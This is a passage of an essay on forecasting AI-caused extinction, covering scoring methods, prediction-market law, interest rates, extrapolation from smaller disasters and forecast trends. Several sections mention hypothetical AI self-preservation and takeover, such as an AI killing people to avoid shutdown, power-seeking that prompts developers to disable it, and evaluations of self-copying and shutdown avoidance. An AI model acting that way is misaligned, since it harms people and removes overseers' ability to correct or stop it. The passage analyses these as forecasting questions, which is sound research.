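On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. Accuracy prizes and reciprocal scoring were statistically indistinguishable, and both beat the lottery. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, accuracy prizes did somewhat better than reciprocal scoring (−0.61 against −0.51).

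Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this study didn't quite test reciprocal scoring. Its participants predicted the forecasts of superforecasters, whom the researchers scored against real outcomes. In the proposed version, two groups predict each other's forecasts, and outcomes play no part in the scoring. An extinction question could only use the proposed version.

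Karger and colleagues used two such groups in a second study. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19, both as things stood and under 13 policy options. The teams did not communicate with each other, but they ranked the policies' effects on 2020 deaths in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

But the combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the reported total was nearly 379,000. The forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and the total had almost reached 317,000 by the end of September. Forecasters could earn their bonus for agreeing with the other team even though both teams' forecasts were far too low. In an anonymous survey, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

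*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends reciprocal scoring for extinction forecasts. The method would probably make forecasters work harder, but given the COVID-19 results, agreement between two expert groups shouldn't count as confirmation of a forecast.

### Settling on a later forecast

A self-resolving market uses a later forecast in place of the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a design in which forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and enter their own. After each entry, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else's payment depends on whether they moved the market toward or away from the final forecast.

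If a forecaster moves the probability from a to b, and the final forecast is f, her payment is

f ln(b/a) + (1 − f) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

This is the change in the logarithmic score, with f in place of the outcome. Suppose each point of the score is worth $1,000 and she raises the forecast from 5% to 10%. She earns $36 if the final forecast is 12% and loses $32 if it is 3%.

The flat fee deals with an incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster who could influence the final forecast would want to push it toward certainty, because agreement on an extreme probability pays better than agreement on a moderate one. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore score her only if enough people with evidence of their own come after her to make her influence negligible, and otherwise pay her the flat fee. The market would need a 1% chance of closing after each entry to average 90 scored forecasters and 10 on the flat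 fee.

They prove that honesty is then each forecaster's best strategy if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, and that they share the same beliefs before seeing their own evidence. It also assumes that one person's evidence wouldn't help predict another's if the true outcome were known. Different evidence must lead to different probabilities, and each person's evidence must be informative but not decisive.

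Extinction by AI almost certainly can't satisfy these conditions, although an urn of colored balls can. Forecasters read many of the same papers, so their evidence overlaps. Caplan and Yudkowsky's disagreement doesn't seem to come from private evidence, and more forecasts from other people would be unlikely to bring their estimates closer.

The design discourages forecasters from all repeating the same number, since anyone who doesn't improve the forecast scores zero. It offers less protection against someone who wants to publicize a high or low risk, because traders who correct that person profit only if later forecasters agree with them, whereas in an ordinary market they could wait for the outcome.

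Srinivasan and colleagues didn't run an experiment, but others have tested simpler self-resolving markets that pay out at their closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* found them practically as accurate as ordinary markets. According to Lehmann, participants in that study estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and a very high proportion failed a comprehension check. Some may not have realized they were in an unusual market. Lehmann also describes a 78-person experiment by Slamka and colleagues in which self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

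Gao and colleagues paid people for reports that matched those of others, under a scheme designed so that no one would gain by lying if everyone else was honest. Over repeated rounds, participants learned to coordinate on dishonest answers that paid more, and they were less truthful than people on a fixed wage. Honesty took no effort in that game, so the result may be too pessimistic for difficult forecasts, where pay can encourage research. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for methods of this kind is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet.

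Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, combine a self-resolving play-money market with a chat. They show that, in theory, participants can reach an equilibrium in which they share their private information directly. For AI risk, this could be more useful than a percentage alone, because readers could examine the reasons behind the forecast.

### Asking the survivors

Isaac King created the Manifold market *If humanity survives to 2100*, which will settle on the AI risk that experts polled in 2100 think people should have assigned in 2023. People who think the risk is high can collect if the experts agree. The experts may know things nobody knows today, such as how hard it was to make powerful AI safe.

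A commenter objected that only survivors will answer. Suppose that in 2023 there was an even chance that advanced AI was "dangerous", with a 90% risk of killing everyone, or "safe", with a 10% risk. The correct probability was then 50%. Survival is nine times as likely if AI was safe, so survivors who know only that they survived should put a 90% chance on the safe version. Their estimate of the danger would be

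0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%

Traders who expect the experts to answer this way should price the market at 18%, even if they believe the risk is 50%.

King partly guards against this by asking what probability it was correct to assign in 2023. Careful experts would ignore their own survival and answer 50%. Another commenter doubted that hindsight would be such a problem, since people take the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis seriously despite having survived it. But historians can read the records of that crisis, while the experts of 2100 might have nothing comparable if humanity survived because nobody built the dangerous AI.

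### Who pays, and for what

| Method | Who bears the cost | What it measures | Chance of extinction, or opinion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up-front bet | The optimist, who may never be repaid | Terms on which a pessimist will borrow | Chance of extinction, mixed with interest and default risk |
| Refuge tickets | Whoever subsidizes the shelter | Demand for protection | Chance of a disaster that the refuge survives |
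| Reciprocal scoring | The organizer, who funds the prizes | Guesses about another group's median | Opinion |
| Self-resolving market | The organizer, who funds the payments | Guesses about the final forecast | Opinion |
| King's poll market | Traders, who wait until 2100 | Guesses about what survivors will say | Opinion, perhaps better informed than today's |

Only the up-front bet makes anyone's profit depend on whether humanity goes extinct, but readers can infer little about the probability from its terms without knowing how else each person could borrow or lend. Reciprocal scoring is the most practical way to get more careful forecasts, since it needs only two groups and a modest prize. Its results would be most credible if the organizers also published each forecaster's own estimate, collected separately from their prediction of the other group's forecast. Readers could then see whether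 a low median reflected what forecasters believed or what they expected others to say.

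## Looking for real-money prices on AI extinction

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet real money on AI, but no cash contract on AI-caused extinction or mass death seems to have attracted any attention. An obscure one could exist, because US-regulated exchanges had over 8,000 types of event contract in May 2026, up from more than 220 in 2021, according to Freewritings.law's *Sports Speculation and the Public Interest* (2026).

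September 2026 would have been a good time to launch a real-money market on AI extinction. Early that month, researchers at the AI company Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill all of humanity within a decade. The next day, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) listed odds of doom from scientists and executives. They ranged from 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton, who called all such estimates "a wild guess") to 99.99% (Roman Yampolskiy).

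The nearest thing to a market on AI danger was a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of October. It stood at 40% on October 10, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). That price is hard to interpret as a measure of risk, because traders might expect a pause if they think the models are dangerous, but a pause would presumably make a disaster less likely.

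Most of the other contracts are about the AI business. In the magazine Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus counted a few dozen markets, with about $25 million in bets, on which AI lab would have the best model on a given date. Kalshi's weekly version relies on Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. He doubted that anyone choosing a supplier or writing a regulation would learn much from these markets.

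### What US law forbids

US law doesn't specifically ban bets on extinction. The Commodity Exchange Act has a "special rule" that lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), Kalshi's regulator, block some event contracts. To be blocked under the rule, a contract must involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that is illegal under federal or state law, or a similar activity that the CFTC has added by rule. The CFTC must also find that the contract is contrary to the public interest.

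The CFTC's own Rule 40.11, from 2011, is stricter because it bans all five categories outright. The law firm Cahill points out that the rule doesn't define the categories or require the public-interest finding, and that nearly every attempt to apply it has led to a dispute. In February 2026 the CFTC withdrew an earlier proposal to change the rule, and in June it published a new one, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

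The agency had approved a final version by December 4. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the new rule bans nothing automatically, but the CFTC expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. A review can take 90 days, or longer if the exchange agrees. If the CFTC hasn't issued an order by the end of the review, trading can continue. In *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, Shaw (2026) objected that the June proposal would approve contracts by default if the CFTC failed to review them. The new rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, so the 2011 ban will last until at least February 2027.

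Extinction isn't one of the five categories, so whether a contract fell into one would depend on how it defined the cause. A contract covering a terrorist who designs a pathogen with a chatbot would involve terrorism, and one covering a nuclear war that began with an AI's false alarm would involve war. A contract limited to an AI that escapes its developers' control would be harder to classify. Someone could argue that killing billions of people is illegal in every state, but it is unclear whether an AI system acting alone can break the law.

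If the CFTC did review an extinction contract, it would consider whether the contract helps people hedge and whether anyone can settle it reliably. An extinction contract would fail both tests, since nobody would be left to receive the payment or settle the contract. A contract on a million deaths would do better on both, but it would also raise the CFTC's concern about manipulation, because someone who caused the deaths could collect the payout.

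The law is a weaker explanation for Polymarket. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* noted in early 2026 that Polymarket had historically operated offshore, which let it concentrate on geopolitics, while US regulators disapproved of "insensitive" markets such as bets about wars. Asterisk counted 199 armed-conflict markets across Polymarket and Kalshi that settle daily or weekly. An offshore exchange that takes bets on military strikes could presumably also take bets on AI disasters.

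### Contracts that pay when someone dies

The exchanges have their own reasons to avoid markets on deaths. On August 30, 2025, amid rumors about Donald Trump's health, Kalshi opened a market on whether he would be out as president that year, and Polymarket opened one two days later. Commentators accused both companies of running "assassination markets", though Fortune thought the charge might be overblown. Molly White criticized the companies for allowing bets on his death in *Trump Jr.-advised prediction markets invite bets on president's demise*.

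Polymarket's contract would pay YES in full if Trump died, but White explained that Kalshi's would settle at the last traded price. She suspected that many bettors hadn't read the fine print. Kalshi's rule reduces the profit from a death but doesn't always remove it. A bettor who bought YES at 5 cents would still make 55 cents a share if news of a serious illness pushed the price to 60 cents before Trump died.

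A market on AI-caused deaths would not work as a forecast if it settled at the last price before the disaster. The disaster would never trigger the full payout, so the price would depend on what traders expected each other to pay just before it.

Kalshi has also backed away from a contract that did not involve deaths. In July 2026 regulators approved its plan for bets on flight cancellations, but social media users warned that someone could force an airport to shut down to win a bet, and Kalshi shelved the contracts. Fortune's *Kalshi tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with JFK airport wager* (2026) reports that it later offered a much narrower one, on whether more than half of flights into New York's JFK airport would be canceled on October 22 and 23. A contract on AI killing a million people would invite a much more serious version of the same complaint.

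### Where the money is

Exchanges also have little to gain. About 90% of Kalshi's trading volume comes from sports, according to Asterisk, and over 80% of Polymarket's comes from sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections. Astral Codex Ten lists "Will AI be misaligned?" among the important questions these exchanges don't seem to cover, and suggests they have little reason to take on the difficulties when sports betting is so lucrative.

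Kalshi did try more useful questions. When it launched in 2021, it ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which attracted only $8,000 each on average. In one, traders put the chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week late that December at 3%. It resolved YES after the Omicron variant arrived.

Thin trading would be a particular problem for a market on extinction. Asterisk found that higher volume was associated with better accuracy only in markets lasting at least 90 days. A decades-long contract would therefore need many traders, but they would have to tie up their money until it ended.

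Exchanges do sometimes list contracts with distant deadlines, though. Hugging Face's *kalshi scraper*, a dataset of Kalshi's contracts, includes one on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099. In April 2026 traders were offering to buy YES at 10 cents and sell it at 13. The contract also ends if Musk dies, so traders probably won't have to wait until 2099, when he would be 128.

### Which reason would be enough?

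The long wait can't fully explain the lack of real-money markets on AI extinction, because an exchange could offer a contract that ends next year. The popularity of sports can't explain it either, because listing another market is cheap, and Polymarket found plenty of traders even for a market on Christ's return. Current US law might stop Kalshi from listing a broadly worded contract, but it is a poor explanation for why an offshore site hasn't listed one.

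Fear of bad publicity would probably be enough to keep Kalshi from listing a contract on AI extinction. It shelved the flight contracts after the regulator had approved them, and a bet on mass death would look far worse.

The payout problem alone would explain the lack of a real-money market on extinction in the strict sense, on any exchange and with any deadline. Survivors could collect on a contract about a million deaths, so the lack of a well-known market there is probably due to bad publicity and weak demand. These explanations could all hold even if traders thought the danger was large, so the missing price is not evidence that the danger is small.

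### Prices of AI companies

Exchanges do list contracts on a crash, but these are probably a poor proxy for extinction risk. On October 10, Polymarket gave a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). The most obvious way for that to happen is for AI to disappoint investors, and extinction by AI would probably then become less likely, at least for a while.

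Kalshi has a contract on a nearly opposite kind of crash, in which AI agents take over the work of intermediaries, white-collar unemployment soars, and a credit and mortgage crisis follows. Rapid progress in AI could make this "Citrini scenario" more likely and a burst bubble less likely. According to Kalshi, traders first put the chance of the Citrini scenario happening before July 2028 at about 10%, and later at over 30%, with more than $14 million traded. Both contracts could resolve to yes without any deaths.

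A company would be worth nothing if humanity went extinct, but a high valuation can still be consistent with a substantial perceived risk of extinction. In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 65.5% chance of a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion when the company first sells shares to the public. Suppose an investor thinks Anthropic will be worth $2 trillion if humanity survives, and puts the chance of extinction at 20%. She might then value it at $1.6 trillion, which is within that range.

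But extinction would also make her cash, her bonds and every other share worthless, so the danger gives her no reason to sell Anthropic and buy something else. She should still value the company at close to $2 trillion relative to other investments. Someone who sees no risk of extinction but thinks the company is worth $1.6 trillion would give a lower valuation than she does. A high valuation may even go with a high risk, if the abilities that make an AI system profitable also make it dangerous.

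### What interest rates can show

The prospect of extinction should have more effect on whether people save or spend. Trevor Chow and the economists Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in early 2023 and developed it in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who think they may soon die have less reason to save. So do people who expect AI to make them rich, because an extra dollar is worth more to them now than it will be once they are rich. Both groups want to lend less and borrow more, which should push up the real interest rate (the rate after inflation).

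Suppose someone can spend a dollar today or lend it and receive 1 + r dollars next year. Let h be the chance of extinction during the year and g the growth in her spending. Let ρ be her impatience, and let γ measure how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer. She is indifferent between spending and lending when

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ / (1 − h)

If ρ is 1%, g is 2% and γ is 1, the real rate is 3.0% with no extinction risk. A 1% annual extinction risk raises it to 4.1%. If growth is instead 10% a year with no extinction risk, the real rate is 11.1%.

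The next table uses the same assumptions to show how much different beliefs about extinction would raise the rate. The first two rows use the probabilities from the Metaculus question on extinction from any cause and from Dillard's Manifold market on AI.

| Total chance of extinction | Rise in the real rate if the risk is spread evenly until 2100 | Rise if all the risk falls in the next ten years |
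| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |
| 14% | 0.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 1.0 points | 7.4 points |

Real yields on long-term government bonds can easily move by 0.2 points in a month for unrelated reasons. If the danger is spread over the century, we can't tell from interest rates whether investors agree with the 1% or the 14%. A widespread belief that everyone may die within ten years should be much easier to detect.

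In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish inferred from low long-term real interest rates that markets expected neither explosive growth nor extinction from AI in the next 30 years. They also found, using data from many countries, that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. Their argument about extinction relies more on theory. Scrooge McDuck disliked this kind of inference and complained about people who say "Bond market says no AI death anytime soon" when they could have contracts "directly about the thing we mean". He settled for creating markets on Manifold.

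Even if the theory is right, a rise in interest rates would be hard to interpret. It could mean investors expect extinction, or that they expect to be rich. It could also come from government borrowing, or from companies competing for money to build data centers.

A low rate is ambiguous too, because it may not reflect the views of the most worried people. Someone who expects extinction can bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as rates rise, while she is still alive to spend the money. But rates will rise only if enough other investors come to share her fear or start saving less for some other reason. If neither happens before the extinction, she loses money even though she was right.

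People who take AI seriously may also save more. Workers who think AI will take their jobs have a reason to save, and so does anyone who expects most income after AGI to go to owners of shares and land. Their saving would push real interest rates down and could hide the effect of other people's fear of extinction.

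## Using smaller AI disasters as questions that can be settled

If an AI failure kills a thousand people, the survivors can still settle their bets and see who forecast it well. For this reason, Scrooge McDuck, the Manifold user who disliked inferring AI risk from bond prices, created a set of markets on AI disasters of increasing size. According to *The curve of AI death*, prices at each size should form something like a bond yield curve, and its slope would show how traders think the danger grows, without anyone having to bet on extinction.

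Questions about smaller disasters can also have short deadlines. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* covers incidents that cause over $100 million in damage during 2026. At one point that year, it stood at 25% with 26 traders.

A few such questions have already settled. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked on Metaculus whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for a disaster of that size in a G20 country before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it 1%, and it resolved NO in January 2025. Someone who said 1% throughout would earn more points than someone who said 20%. If the attack had happened, the first person would have lost many more points than the second, and both would still have been alive to be scored. The NO is weak evidence about who was right, since it was only 1.2 times as likely under the 1% forecast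 as under the 20% forecast.

### From 100 deaths to 5% of humanity

| Harm caused by AI | Deadline | Probability | Platform | Forecasters or traders | Date of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | 80% | Metaculus | 141 | October 2025 |
| 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2030 | 71% | Manifold | 71 | Apparently 2025 |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Before 2032 | 40% | Metaculus | 41 | October 2025 |
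| A million deaths, rogue AI only | Before 2040 | 15% | Manifold | 8 | Undated |
| Over 5% of humanity within three months | Before 2030 | 5% | Manifold | 7 | Apparently early 2025 |

The two platforms roughly agree about the smallest disasters, whose questions have attracted the most people. The prices for larger disasters are much less reliable. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* stood at 18% with nine traders, above the price for one million deaths, although the million-deaths market has a stricter rule about cause. In early 2025, according to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, Scrooge McDuck's own markets stood at 55% for a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths before 2029 and 56% for one with at least 10,000. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

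In its June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

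Experts and superforecasters also gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it ever happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of about 16% by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Metaculus forecasts a 40% chance of a disaster causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage by almost the same date, and any disaster that large would also pass the panel's threshold. The Metaculus question also requires a malfunction, which should make its forecast lower. These figures are hard to reconcile. The Metaculus forecast looks less reliable, because it comes from 41 people who chose to answer and it was 25% in early 2025.

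Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, gave a 9.7% chance that AI would cause a million deaths within ten years, with individual answers from 1% to 40%. They gave a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would do so, with answers from 10% to 30%. They could start from the historical record for pandemics, where four pandemics in the past century imply about a 34% chance per decade. AI has no comparable record, which probably explains much of the wider spread in the AI answers.

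Higher figures often come from looser definitions of catastrophe. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85%. But either $100 billion in damage or the collapse of privacy would count as a catastrophe in that study.

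### Extending the line to extinction

In many kinds of disaster, larger events are rarer in a fairly regular way. Under a power law, the chance of at least N deaths is

P(N) = c × N^(−a)

so every tenfold increase in deaths divides the chance by the same number, 10^a. *The curve of AI death* recommends some such curve as a starting point for AI, because plagues, wars and financial disasters follow one.

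Two forecasts are enough to fit the line. On Metaculus, the chance falls from 80% at 100 deaths to 40% at 1,000, so 10^a is 2 and a is 0.30. Going from 1,000 deaths to all 8.2 billion people takes 6.9 more tenfold steps, and each one halves the chance:

0.40 × 2^(−6.9) ≈ 0.0033

The chance of AI killing everyone before 2032 would then be about 0.33%.

The answer depends heavily on the slope. The next table keeps the forecast for 100 deaths at 80% and varies the forecast for 1,000. The 40% and 25% are real Metaculus forecasts, and the other two are for comparison.

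| Forecast for 1,000 deaths | a | A million deaths | 10% of humanity | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.12 | 25% | 11% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.7% | 0.33% |
| 25% | 0.51 | 0.8% | 0.03% | 0.008% |
| 8% | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00001% | 0.000001% |

When the 1,000-death forecast rose from 25% to 40% during 2025, the implied risk of extinction rose about fortyfold, which could have happened without anyone on Metaculus changing their mind about extinction.

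Mixing deaths and money makes the extrapolation even less reliable. Between the two Metaculus questions, the death threshold rises tenfold but the damage threshold rises 200-fold. If forecasters were mainly thinking about money, the probability halves with each 200-fold increase in severity instead of each tenfold increase, so it falls much more slowly. On that basis, and with each death counted as $10 million, as in Manifold's $1 billion market, the same 80% and 40% forecasts would imply a 7.4% chance of extinction instead of 0.33%.

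More data would be of limited help. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fitted many kinds of curve to long records of annual conflict deaths. The median curve gave a zero chance of extinction per year, but the 95th percentile was 5.02%, which the post calls "way too high". Among the largest conflicts, frequency also falls faster with size than a single power law would predict. A power law has to fail at some point, since it treats going from 8 billion deaths to 16 billion as no harder than going from 4 billion to 8 billion.

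*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the whole approach, arguing that extinction by AI is too unlike any past event for induction to give its odds. This objection seems right about the precise figure, but the calculation can still show that someone's forecasts are inconsistent. For example, someone might think AI disasters follow a power law and give an 80% chance of one that kills at least 100 people by some date, a 25% chance of one that kills at least 1,000, and a 5% chance of extinction. The first two forecasts imply a 0.008% chance of extinction.

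### Whether an AI would stop halfway

Someone who expects an AI takeover can accept all the small-disaster forecasts and still reject extrapolating from them to larger disasters. A faulty control system that kills people has no goal that killing more would advance. But an AI that kills people to avoid being shut down has no reason to stop at a tenth of humanity, because the survivors could still shut it down and would now be trying to. This is why Yudkowsky expects AI to kill either almost nobody or everybody.

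On this view, accidents follow a power law, and a takeover adds the same probability to the curve at every threshold. Suppose the chance of a takeover that kills everyone before 2032 is 5%. Subtracting it from the two Metaculus forecasts, 80% and 40%, leaves 75% and 35% for accidents. A power law through those points gives a 0.2% chance of an accident that kills everyone, so the total risk of extinction is 5.2%, compared with 0.33% under the simple power law. Both curves fit the two forecasts exactly, so we can't use forecasts about small disasters to determine which curve is right.

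*The curve of AI death* questions whether anyone knows enough to move so far from the usual curve, and calls the arguments for doing so "pre-paradigmatic thought experiments". But the usual curve is based on wars and plagues, and grouping AI with them is also an assumption.

Small disasters may be a different sort of event from large ones. In the comments on Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, a user asked whether a large fleet of self-driving cars would count if it killed 1,000 people over the years while being safer than human drivers. The answer was yes, so a question like this partly measures how widely people use AI.

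A partial disaster might also make a total one less likely. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity. Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year* is a market on whether AI agents will have killed 100 people more than a year before any event that kills a billion. Its price was 87%, but it had only five traders and no settled method for counting the deaths, so the price is little more than a sign that a few traders find early warnings plausible.

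### Asking what would change the forecast

In a conditional tree, which doesn't need a curve, forecasters choose an early event and estimate the risk of catastrophe if it happens and if it doesn't. The two estimates show in advance how much they should revise their forecast once the outcome is known.

McCaslin and colleagues built theirs by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on AI extinction. They turned the answers into 75 questions. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues put the four most informative on Metaculus, together with the question on whether AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive before 2100. The early events are:

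- Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030.
- Before 2030, AI systems shut at least a small share of a country's people out of something important, such as their money or a national election.
- Before 2050, developers try to disable an AI because it has been seeking power, for instance by hacking or by manipulating people.
- Before 2050, AI kills more than a million people and the policy response is insufficient.

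For an early event E and extinction U, a consistent forecaster's answers must satisfy

P(U) = P(E) × P(U given E) + (1 − P(E)) × P(U given no E)

Take the last event. The forecast on Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) was once 75%, with 23 forecasters, and by October 2025 it was 80%, with 34. If the chance of a million deaths by 2050 is 10%, roughly what Samotsvety gave for a single decade, the chance of the whole event is 8%. Metaculus had 2% for extinction. Now suppose a forecaster who accepts these figures thinks the risk would be 1% without the event. For her answers to average 2%, she has to put the risk with the event at 13.5%:

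0.08 × 13.5% + 0.92 × 1% = 2%

If the event happens, her forecast should rise by 11.5 points, and if 2050 passes without it, her forecast should fall by one. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall are each 0.92 points, for an average move of 1.8 points. The two weighted changes must be equal, because someone who expected to become more worried on average should already be more worried.

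The same formula can expose bad prices. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, which had eight traders, priced the power-seeking event at 66%. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* priced extinction at 45% with that event and 13% without it. Together, these prices imply a 34% risk of extinction, more than twice the price in Dillard's much busier market.

McCaslin and colleagues compared questions by calculating what share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction each answer would remove on average. A question whose answer revealed for certain whether extinction would happen would score 100%. Among eight superforecasters, the million-deaths question averaged 6.3%, and no other question scored above 3.6%. The best of ten popular AI questions from existing platforms scored 0.28%. Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average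 nine times as informative as the popular ones. The sample was small, and the superforecasters made many of these forecasts very quickly. Still, a reader who follows the most popular AI questions probably learns very little about extinction.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried participants

People who disagree about extinction might agree on which early events would settle the argument. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly through the funder Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated online and talked in pairs on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

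Skeptics and a more worried group forecast the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The term covered extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts credited the reaction of the public and policymakers to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

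Including less complete disasters didn't bring the groups' forecasts closer together either. The skeptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years was 1%, and the other group's was 32%. The skeptics' figure is eight times their forecast for existential catastrophe, but the gap between the groups is wider in percentage points than on that question.

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 early questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about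 5%.

A question can matter to one person without doing much to resolve the disagreement between the groups. For at least half the people in each group, some question was 5–10% as informative as an oracle would be. For someone with a 25% forecast, such a question might have a one-in-five chance of YES, where YES would lower her forecast to 6.2% and NO would raise it to 29.7%. But the worried participants' best questions were mostly about whether researchers can make AI systems reliably pursue intended goals, while the skeptics wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI actually seeking power. Progress on most AI capabilities, and AI's near-term effects on the economy, would have changed neither group's forecasts much.

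*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests that one reason is that people who disagree often divide up the world differently, so a list of shared questions may miss what each side's view depends on. More generally, as the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out, if a single question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

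Much of the disagreement also concerns events long after 2030. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried group). But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. The skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years. The worried group saw a 40% chance.

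## Following the forecasts from 2018 to 2026

The two groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' debate moved only a little in eight weeks, while Metaculus forecasts have moved much further over several years. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would end in near extinction, but by August 2025 they gave 22%.

A forecast can fall because forecasters have become more hopeful or because different people are answering the question. Some comparisons over time also mix figures that Metaculus calculated in different ways.

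### Dating an old forecast

Metaculus charts each question's forecast over time, but many older figures, with their ranges and numbers of forecasters, survive only in saved copies of its pages. A copy's contents can be much older than the date it was saved. One copy of the near-extinction question, saved in autumn 2025, shows a forecast of 68% from 226 forecasters, but the news headlines beside the question are from October 2024. The actual forecast in late October 2025 was 30%, from 309 forecasters.

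The number of forecasters usually rises over time, so it is a good way to put copies in order, but it can fall when people withdraw their forecasts. jzima's extinction question went from about 1,800 forecasters and 371 comments in October 2025 to about 1,700 forecasters and 374 comments in November, so only the number of comments puts those two copies in the right order.

The next table puts the readings in order. Numbers in brackets are forecasters or traders, where known. The Metaculus columns show community predictions.

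| Date | Global catastrophe by 2100 | AI is the cause, if one occurs | Near extinction, if AI is the cause | Human extinction by 2100, any cause | Market: AI wipes out humanity by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | | | | 1% | |
| About spring 2023 | | | | | 25% |
| About autumn 2023 | | | | 0.3% | |
| March 2024 | 36% | | | 2% | |
| September 2024 | | 35% (368) | 65% | | |
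| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% (226) | | |
| About late 2024 | | | 57% (230) | | |
| January 2025 | | 36.9% (380) | | 1% (1,285) | |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | | 12–13% |
| First half of 2025 | | 30% (384) | 45% (241) | | |
| August 2025 | 35% (398) | 25% (415) | 22% | | |
| October 2025 | 33% (413) | 27% (433) | 30% (309) | 1% (about 1,800) | |
| November 2025 | 35% (413) | | | 1% (about 1,700) | |
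| June 2026 | | 25% (468) | 30% (329) | | 14% (814) |

The first market price is from Stat Significant's *The AI Forecast*, an undated newsletter article that mentions the fake pictures of the pope that spread in early 2023 and looks ahead to the 2024 election. The article doesn't name the market, so the price may not be from Dillard's market. The last price is from a copy of Dillard's Manifold profile on Accrue.

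The apparent trend in the extinction column depends on which dates are compared. The forecast was 1% in both 2019 and 2025, but it rose sevenfold between autumn 2023 and March 2024, then halved by January. These changes amount to one or two percentage points near the bottom of the scale, so I wouldn't infer a trend from them.

### Besiroglu's three tables

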